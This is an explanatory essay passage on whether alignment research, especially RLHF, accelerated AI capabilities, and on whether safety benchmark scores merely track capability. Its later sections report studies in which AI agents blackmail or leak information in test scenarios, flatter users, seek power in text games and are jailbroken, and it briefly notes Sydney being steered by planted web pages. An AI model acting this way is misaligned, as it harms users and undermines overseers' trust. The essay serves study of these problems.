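These cases show that people control models for political ends, but they are weaker evidence that alignment researchers made this possible. Word filters are much older than language models, and a company can write hidden instructions without any new research. A government can also ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Training a model to refuse thousands of prompts draws more on alignment research. Better methods could also make manipulation harder to notice. Grok's praise of Hitler drew attention to its new instructions, and an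 owner with more precise control could have changed the model's politics without causing it to praise Hitler.

The same methods can also undo censorship. Western models have given censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese. Their developers probably did not intend this, but the models learned it from Chinese text shaped by government control. A developer who wanted to correct the answers would have to change the model's behavior, and that requires the tools that worry Ball and Hackemann.

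Some people draw the more radical conclusion that alignment researchers should stop trying to make models' restrictions unbreakable. They might welcome jailbreaks (prompts that get around those restrictions) as insurance for freedom, much as people use private networks to get around internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would make it easier for criminals to hurt people, and the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision.

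### What to use in place of the distinction

Ngo would rather support high-integrity scientific research than "alignment research". He values work that aims at deep understanding, by people who have shown they will criticise their own side. He wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when those beliefs turn out to be false. Arguments about marginal differences remind him of an investor who sees that the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. If an argument relies on something nobody can check, such as what would have happened if a team had not published, he would by default treat it as a rationalisation.

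One commenter thought a community that enforced this last rule would demand too much conformity and rule out many good plans. Another found no practical rule in *What just happened?* for doing alignment research without improving capability. Ngo also recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for many others. He thinks this would stop them from joining a race on the grounds that they are "the good guys". But a defender of the companies' safety-minded staff used similar reasoning to argue that worried people should help build AI rather than leave it to people who aren't worried.

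Critch wants researchers to predict how particular people will use their results, and admits that he has no simple method for this. His advice is hard to combine with Ngo's, because following it means forecasting what companies, governments and rivals will do, and Ngo thinks people distort such forecasts to suit themselves. Writing down each forecast would help with both concerns, since others could then see whether it came true.

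Marks still thinks the benefits of each kind of work have to be counted. One of his favourite proposals for slowing the race would require AI companies to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research that they publish. This would give outsiders more evidence for judging the companies, and nobody would have to settle the history first.

Guest and colleagues keep a version of the distinction but draw it within alignment research. They suggest that governments and charities favour the alignment work that most reduces large-scale risks relative to how much more useful it makes AI, since companies already have good reason to pay for usefulness. They also want to limit who can build and release the most powerful systems. Ball and Hackemann ask for independent tests of what a model suppresses and franker discussion of misuse in research papers, but they also want many developers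 to compete, so that no company or government controls what people can learn from AI. These proposals conflict, because restricting powerful AI to a few developers gives each more control over what users see, while allowing many to build it raises the chance that one of them will be reckless.

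## Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

Critics of alignment research cite RLHF more than any other method, because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Estimates of how much it sped up AI range from a few days to several months. They differ mostly because people disagree about whether a chatbot trained in some simpler way would have been just as popular, and about how soon somebody else would have used RLHF.

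### From backflips to language models

In 2017 reinforcement learning worked best when a program could compute the score, as in a game. Nobody knew how to write a formula for how well a robot had cleaned a table, and a robot trained on a crude formula might score highly without cleaning anything. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the score from people. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with a very unusual body.

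Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from simulated robots or Atari games, and chose the better one. Most of the standard tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of human time, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour. The researchers were partly responding to worries that an AI system's goals might not match human values. They also had a capability reason, since they expected the method to "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

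In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that he and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, tried the method on an older type of language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, and its follow-up paper improved the method enough that it seemed ready for products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which produced InstructGPT.

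### How RLHF works

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting "supervised" model was the starting point for RLHF and is also the best comparison for it.

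The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, from four to nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the team trained a second network, called a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number r. The gap between two rewards gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

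Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. For each pair, the training program adjusts the reward model to lower this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, it gives that choice an 88% probability, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

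In the last step, the supervised model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average value of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it. The second term penalizes drifting from the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people ranked, so without the penalty the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text well, because RLHF alone had lowered its scores on some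 other tasks.

The model that maximises this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β), so RLHF shifts probability among answers that the supervised model could already produce. Suppose that the supervised model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, that right answers score one point more than wrong ones, and that β is 0.2. RLHF then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148, and the model is right 60% of the time. Users will find it far more capable, even though it has learned no new facts.

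### Why people preferred the small model

In OpenAI's best-known result, the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The final RLHF run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better use of money than training larger models.

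The contractors who judged the results had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT may have learned their particular tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues asked new contractors who had supplied no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often. The team also trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. But the new contractors came from the same agencies as the old ones and may have shared some of their tastes. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Ngo conceded that allowing for this kind of overfitting could bring the hundredfold advantage "a long way down".

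Ngo also describes the larger model in the comparison as one with supervised fine-tuning, but it was the original GPT-3. The result therefore combines the effects of the example answers and RLHF. A comparison with the largest supervised model separates the two better, and InstructGPT won that 73% of the time. On the reward model's scale, that is a gap of 1.0 points, while InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is a gap of 1.7. By this rough measure, RLHF accounted for somewhat more than half of the improvement over GPT-3, and the example answers for the rest.

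People's preferences are also weak evidence of how much a model knows. In one published example, a user asks about a piece of code, and GPT-3 responds with a list of multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explains the code, though not quite correctly. But GPT-3 answered the question in about half of its attempts, so RLHF mostly made the model more reliable at using an ability it already had.

### Ten billion dollars

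Christiano published his defence of RLHF about two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had built it for ordinary users instead of software developers and made it easy to try, and because it showed the public progress they had missed since GPT-3. He thought the public would have noticed this progress soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also argued that RLHF mainly makes AI more useful and does not seem to increase the abilities that pose the most direct risk. He compared holding back RLHF to slow AI down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist new ones.

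Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. He also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once expected RLHF to have little commercial effect, reasoning that otherwise people who cared more about capability would be working on it. Christiano answered that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done so once it did.

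Christiano called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable". He argued that if one product gets that much credit, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer should too, and the total would be many times the actual investment. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole. If a company needed both of its founders to survive, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company. Christiano later noted that for independent causes, the squares of the effects add up. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

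Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, including spending inside companies such as Google. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and he feared that ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google.

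These guesses are about ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF also depends on how much it contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave no percentage, and the 10% in this table is only an illustration.

| | Effect of releasing ChatGPT | Share due to RLHF | Effect of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 10% (illustrative) | about 1–3 days |
| Habryka | 8–16 weeks | at least 50% | at least 4–8 weeks |

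In a footnote he added much later, Christiano separately guessed at his own contribution. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He guessed he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He didn't think bringing forward a wake-up call like ChatGPT by a week did much harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that losing a week mattered little.

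Even sixteen weeks is less than a sixth of the two years that were fatal in Soares's toy model, though other projects added weeks too.

### Would good examples have been enough?

Four months after this exchange, researchers at Meta and several universities published a test of Christiano's claim that good examples would have worked nearly as well. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, using no reinforcement learning or human ratings. They then asked crowd workers to compare the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. LIMA could also hold a conversation, and it became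 much better at this when the team added 30 sample dialogues to its training data.

LIMA makes it hard to argue that a good assistant needs RLHF. But DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so comparing it with LIMA does not isolate the effect of the training method. The researchers also wrote examples in the style of an AI assistant after ChatGPT had shown what a popular one looked like. And LIMA was less dependable when users wanted something harmful, handling only six of ten prompts with malicious intent safely.

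Votes like these can also reward style over substance. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples and one on 1,000 examples of a specific task. On school mathematics problems, the task-specific version got far more answers right, but the LIMA version won more of the head-to-head preference votes. This result weakens LIMA as evidence that a few examples can replace RLHF, and it equally weakens the claim that InstructGPT was worth a hundredfold increase in size. The result matters less for ChatGPT's popularity, which depended on what people liked.

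RLHF could have had a large effect even though it uses little computation, as other such methods have. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training computation would produce the same gain as various improvements made after pretraining. Most of the improvements they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase, though fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. If training computation grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic once reported, a fivefold increase takes a little over eight months.

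Those figures come from methods such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. RLHF is not one of the five types in the review, so the figures don't measure its value. They do show that a company without RLHF would have had other cheap ways to improve its models. It could have combined several of them with fine-tuning on good examples, which may be the most realistic guess at how chatbots would have been built if OpenAI had never developed RLHF.

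### Chatbots that reportedly lacked RLHF

A few weeks after Habryka and Christiano's first exchange, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, began to threaten and insult its users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations and had not used RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that supervised training alone produces an "economically unviable" product. Ngo also cites Sydney as evidence that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant to use.

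Microsoft has not confirmed the guess about how it trained Sydney, and other commenters offered different explanations. One thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, noting that Sydney repeated itself a lot. This commenter had not seen that in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, two earlier systems that reportedly lacked RLHF. Another pointed out that Sydney could search the web, so users could steer it by planting pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame but doubted it, and he offered to bet that Microsoft could not fix the problem with more supervised training alone.

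Two of OpenAI's models seem to offer a cleaner comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, the model in the LIMA study, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen tests in which the newer model was only modestly better. A commenter who had tried conversing with the older model found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better from the first day. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two versions.

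Another difficulty with this comparison is that the older model had also learned from human ratings. The comparison therefore shows how much reinforcement learning adds to training on ratings, but not how well a model would do without ratings. Some people use "RLHF" for both methods and others only for the one with reinforcement learning, so two people can disagree about whether a chatbot "had RLHF" while agreeing on how its developer trained it.

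Text-davinci-003 came out days before ChatGPT. One user found the two about equally good, but only ChatGPT became a sensation, which favours Christiano's view that the free chat interface was decisive. InstructGPT had not attracted comparable attention earlier in 2022 either. RLHF alone was not enough to make a model famous, but it may still have been necessary to make a company willing to release a chatbot to the public.

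Average quality is a poor guide to whether to release a chatbot. Suppose two chatbots usually give equally good answers, but one insults the user in one conversation out of 1,000 and the other in one out of 10,000. In a test with 300 prompts, probably neither would insult anyone. With ten million conversations a day, the first would insult 10,000 people and the second 1,000. A commenter guessed that RLHF has only a modest effect on good answers but a larger one on how often a model gives bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how often it gives bad answers. Neither LIMA's 300 prompts nor InstructGPT's win rates can rule this out.

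### Who else would have done it?

Christiano thought somebody was certain to use RLHF eventually. Other researchers' work partly supports him. His 2017 paper cites work from as early as 2011 on learning from human ratings and rankings, and presents its main contribution as making the idea work with large neural networks. By 2019 other researchers had also used human feedback as a reward in dialogue and translation. None of these projects led to anything like ChatGPT, but they show that the basic idea was already available to other researchers.

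Habryka wanted stronger evidence: a team that had built RLHF for large language models without ties to Christiano or his colleagues. The obvious candidates, Anthropic and DeepMind, don't qualify, because people from OpenAI led Anthropic and also led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, and DeepMind researchers co-authored the 2017 paper. Hassabis has said that he expected RLHF to fail on Sparrow because it seemed too easy, and that the team went ahead anyway. Since the head of the leading rival lab had doubts, RLHF might have arrived there noticeably later without Irving.

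Christiano thought John Schulman at OpenAI would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 did so well. Christiano also believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and would probably have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had warned him forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

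A critic in the same debate argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good if others would have done it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano replied that the main effect of almost all science is to get something done earlier. Starting on RLHF early brought forward both its benefits and its costs, and the question is which were larger.

He has conceded that he misjudged the benefits. He expected the harder methods that RLHF was meant to lead to, such as debate, to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he now thinks he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work went poorly on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. Alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit small models. He considers this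 the best argument that his work had little impact. He thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their role in training large language models in the first place.

### Human feedback after ChatGPT

As of 2026, human ratings are one of several sources of reward in post-training, along with judgements by AI models and automatic checks. AI companies do not publish what share of their post-training still depends on human feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how much it directly contributes to today's models. Christiano's team had discussed how that share might fall if a model became capable enough to predict people's judgements without new ratings. A company that had skipped RLHF could then start with those predictions.

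Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is older than RLHF. Christiano and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by noting that reinforcement learning's recent successes had come on tasks with a well-specified reward, and they developed RLHF for tasks without one. Running tests on a model's code gives a well-specified reward. A developer can replace the reward r in the RLHF formula with 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and then needs neither raters nor a reward model. Somebody would surely have thought of training models this way without RLHF.

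RLHF's practical contribution may be larger. Irving's team had to build a lot of software before it could apply RLHF to language models, and the work on InstructGPT showed that reinforcement learning could improve a very large model at low cost. Engineers could reuse much of that experience when the reward came from a test instead of a person. If this led sooner to models that reason well about mathematics and code, RLHF sped up AI in a way that Christiano and Habryka left out, since they argued about ChatGPT's popularity and the money it attracted. But a company that wanted to train on checkable tasks would have had good reason to build the software anyway.

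### What could settle the question

An experiment could settle the dispute over training methods. A developer would take one base model from 2022 and make three chatbots with the same budget for human labour. The first would learn only from example conversations, the second would also imitate its own highest-rated answers, and the third would be trained with full RLHF. Large numbers of people, including some trying to provoke the chatbots, would then use them through identical websites without knowing which was which. Christiano would be right that RLHF made little difference if as many users came back to the first chatbot as to the others and it embarrassed its maker no more often. Habryka would be right if the maker would have had to withdraw the first chatbot within a week.

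The timing is harder to establish, and most of the evidence is in company records. OpenAI's records would show whether the ChatGPT team had a version without RLHF and thought it good enough to release. Records at Google and Meta might show whether anyone there had planned similar training before November 2022, and what they expected from it. Board papers at Microsoft and Google could help explain the $10 billion by showing which spending the companies had decided on before ChatGPT became popular.

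How quickly other companies adopted RLHF after ChatGPT is much weaker evidence. It shows how long they needed to copy a method they had seen succeed, but Habryka claims that without OpenAI's alignment researchers, these companies would have taken longer to realize RLHF was worth trying.

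## Do safety and capability scores rise together?

Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI depend on guesses about what companies would have done without it. Test scores give more direct evidence on the related question of whether a model that does well on safety tests is usually just more capable. If it is, a company can report progress on safety every time it trains a larger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how easily this kind of safetywashing could happen. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, compares common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with a general measure of capability. The group included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who wrote the 2022 questionnaire on side effects.

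### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They analysed the chat and base models separately. They standardised the scores on each benchmark, because the benchmarks use different scales, by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average.

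They then used principal component analysis to combine the twelve scores into one capability score. This score is the first principal component, the weighted sum on which the models differ most when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If all twelve weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models' actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores and 78.3% of the variation in the base models'.

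Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. It is 100% if both scores put them in the same order and −100% if one order is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

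where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The capability scores in this example come from the study, but the safety scores are invented.

| Chat model | Capability score (rank) | Ethics quiz (rank) | Jailbreaks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (1) | 71% (1) | 55% (4) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (2) | 60% (3) | 62% (3) |
| Falcon 40B | 0.54 (3) | 63% (2) | 40% (5) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 48% (4) | 90% (1) |
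| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 30% (5) | 70% (2) |

On the ethics quiz, only two models change places, each by one rank, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 90%. For jailbreaks, Σd² = 9 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 32 and ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −60%. A company that trained a more capable model could expect it to do better on the quiz without trying, but worse on jailbreaks unless the company worked to prevent them. Five models are too few for a real study, because a random ordering would give a ρ of 90% or more about one time in 24.

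### Which safety scores follow capability

As a yardstick, Ren and colleagues found that pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% among the chat models. They regarded anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday right and wrong | 82.2% |
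| ANLI | Language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
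| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

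The study measured alignment, meaning how well models match people's preferences, mainly with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and scores on both rise much as scores on capability tests do. This result fits the dispute about InstructGPT, since people prefer answers that are correct and well written. On ethics, more capable models are better at saying what is right, but they tend to behave somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI's games, and they flatter users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge are more likely to rise with capability than scores on tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying even on this distinction without measuring.

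How strongly a calibration score correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula used. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but for simple right-or-wrong predictions the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second has 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. The Brier score therefore reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% when they measured only the calibration error.

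They estimated that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. As an example of the resulting confusion, they cited a set of questions in BBQ for which the text supplies the answer, included to check whether a model can read the passage. Scores on this set had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, but Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

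### Safety research as whatever capability does not supply

Based on these measurements, Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as a set of clearly stated goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Making models harder to jailbreak would qualify, but a team that raised TruthfulQA scores would have to show that the gain was larger than its model's extra capability would explain. They ask designers of new safety benchmarks to publish the correlation with capability, and companies not to claim safety progress on tests that a larger model would have passed anyway. They also advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain or get worse with scaling, rather than those that scaling will probably solve.

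This definition is much easier to check than one based on a researcher's intentions. It also guards against safetywashing, which Ren and colleagues blame on ordinary incentives: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their work in terms that funders like.

But the result depends on which models exist at the time. ANLI's questions were written to fool the best language models of the day, and the test may once have measured something other than general ability. By 2024 it mostly measured general ability. A project could therefore stop being safety research within a few years, even if the work itself stayed the same. Ren and colleagues accept this, and think researchers should expect the list of safety problems to change.

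"Separable" is also an odd word for the weapons benchmark. Its correlation with capability is −87.5%, almost as strong as that of any test in the study, because it is a knowledge test with the score inverted. The benchmark is useful because a company cannot improve its score just by training a more capable model.

A benchmark can also be a poor measure of what researchers want to know. Oversight researchers use GPQA because its questions are too hard for non-experts to check. They want to know whether a non-expert with an AI assistant can find the right answer, which models' own GPQA scores don't measure. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods are repackaged capability work, but the correlation between GPQA scores and capability scores supports only the claim that GPQA is a capability test.

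Other fields had no benchmark to correlate with capability scores. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research for this reason, and no test exists for the theories of agency that Soares wants to protect. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for machine learning safety. Their data show that clever verbal arguments are bad at predicting which benchmark scores rise with capability, but not that theory fails to help with systems nobody has built yet.

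### What a correlation across models leaves open

The study doesn't show that safety research makes AI more capable, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of this. A developer that uses ten times as much computation for training will usually get a model with more knowledge, better reasoning and higher scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, even if it employs no safety researchers. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores were about as closely related to the amount of training computation (83.1%) as to their capability score. The most natural reading is that capability research raises some safety scores, whereas Soares worries that safety research makes AI more capable.

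A high correlation also cannot show that a particular method works by adding capability. Suppose researchers find a way to remove ten points' worth of false beliefs from every model, with no other effect. All the truthfulness scores rise by ten points, the order of the models stays the same, and the correlation with capability remains 81.2%. To detect this kind of progress, researchers have to compare a model with a copy that received the new training. Ren and colleagues agree that such comparisons are informative, but they think researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular.

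The sample was limited to 26 chat models with downloadable weights, and eight of them were different sizes from one family, Qwen-1.5. If the developer trained those eight in a similar way, they provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would.

### Are more capable models better aligned now?

Newer studies broadly support the earlier findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability was strongly negative. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

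They also looked closely at BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other measures of bias. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

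Desai and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about all such correlations. They found that two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used a language model as the judge, and that this mattered more than whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. TruthfulQA and GPQA may therefore resemble capability tests partly because they are multiple-choice, as many of those tests are. Format cannot be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench uses open conversation and also has a high correlation.

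Safety benchmarks that have low correlations with capability do not all measure the same quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that these benchmarks mostly had little correlation with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests. In Desai and colleagues' results, models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so a company could truthfully call the same model safer or worse depending on which refusals it counted.

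Tests of AI agents, which act through software tools, show an even weaker link with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Among models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 60% with success at customer-service tasks. But more capable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information, a correlation of −44%. When the researchers added more models, for a total of 40, this correlation shrank to −16%, though the change could have been due to chance. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 8% in the first group and 34% in the larger one.

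Which company made a model seemed to matter more. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Wang and colleagues compared the seven organisations that had enough models. After allowing for capability, they found that differences between organisations accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the remaining variation in resistance to jailbreaks. They did not test why, but safety training is an obvious candidate. If it is the reason, a company can change these behaviours without changing how much its models know.

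Wang and colleagues also found that a small sample can be misleading. Results from seven models seemed to show a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation above 50% or below −50%.

Incompetence can also look like safety. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets a good score. Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. Under the intent definition of alignment, failing at a harmful task is not evidence that an agent is aligned.

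Two other results support this. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 10% between models' safety and their user ratings in Chatbot Arena. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that attacks often succeeded against models trained for reasoning, particularly versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, even though these models did well on reasoning tests.

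*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more hopeful. Its author, who works on alignment, thinks that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written rules. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate the author's impressions rather than data. This is compatible with the weak correlations across companies, since each company's new models can be better aligned than its old ones because of better alignment training as well as greater capability. The author does not expect the improvement to be enough, because more capable models also do work in which mistakes do more harm. If a model misbehaves half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, it causes five times as much harm.

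### What safety training costs

Experiments on the alignment tax give better evidence about cause, because they compare the same model before and after safety training. Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" to describe losses they saw while training InstructGPT. RLHF made GPT-3 worse at two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), at choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. Adding a pretraining term to the training formula reduced all four losses. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on the other three. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well, because it greatly lowered the reward and still didn't restore the reading scores.

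The tax returned, more severely, with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of responses had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other, called SafeChain, had long chains of thought. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the short-refusal experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version and also tried having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before fine-tuning.

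| Model and safety data | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, no safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 32B, short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| 32B, long chains of thought | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| 7B, no safety training | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| 7B, short refusals | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| 7B, short refusals in its own words | 48.7% | 1.9% |

The two studies used different reasoning tests, so the 32B and 7B accuracies are not directly comparable, but each model's loss was large. Short refusals left the 32B model worse at reasoning than the ordinary chat model it was built from, which scored 40.8%. Reasoning training had also created much of the safety problem, raising the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% in the chat model to 60.4%.

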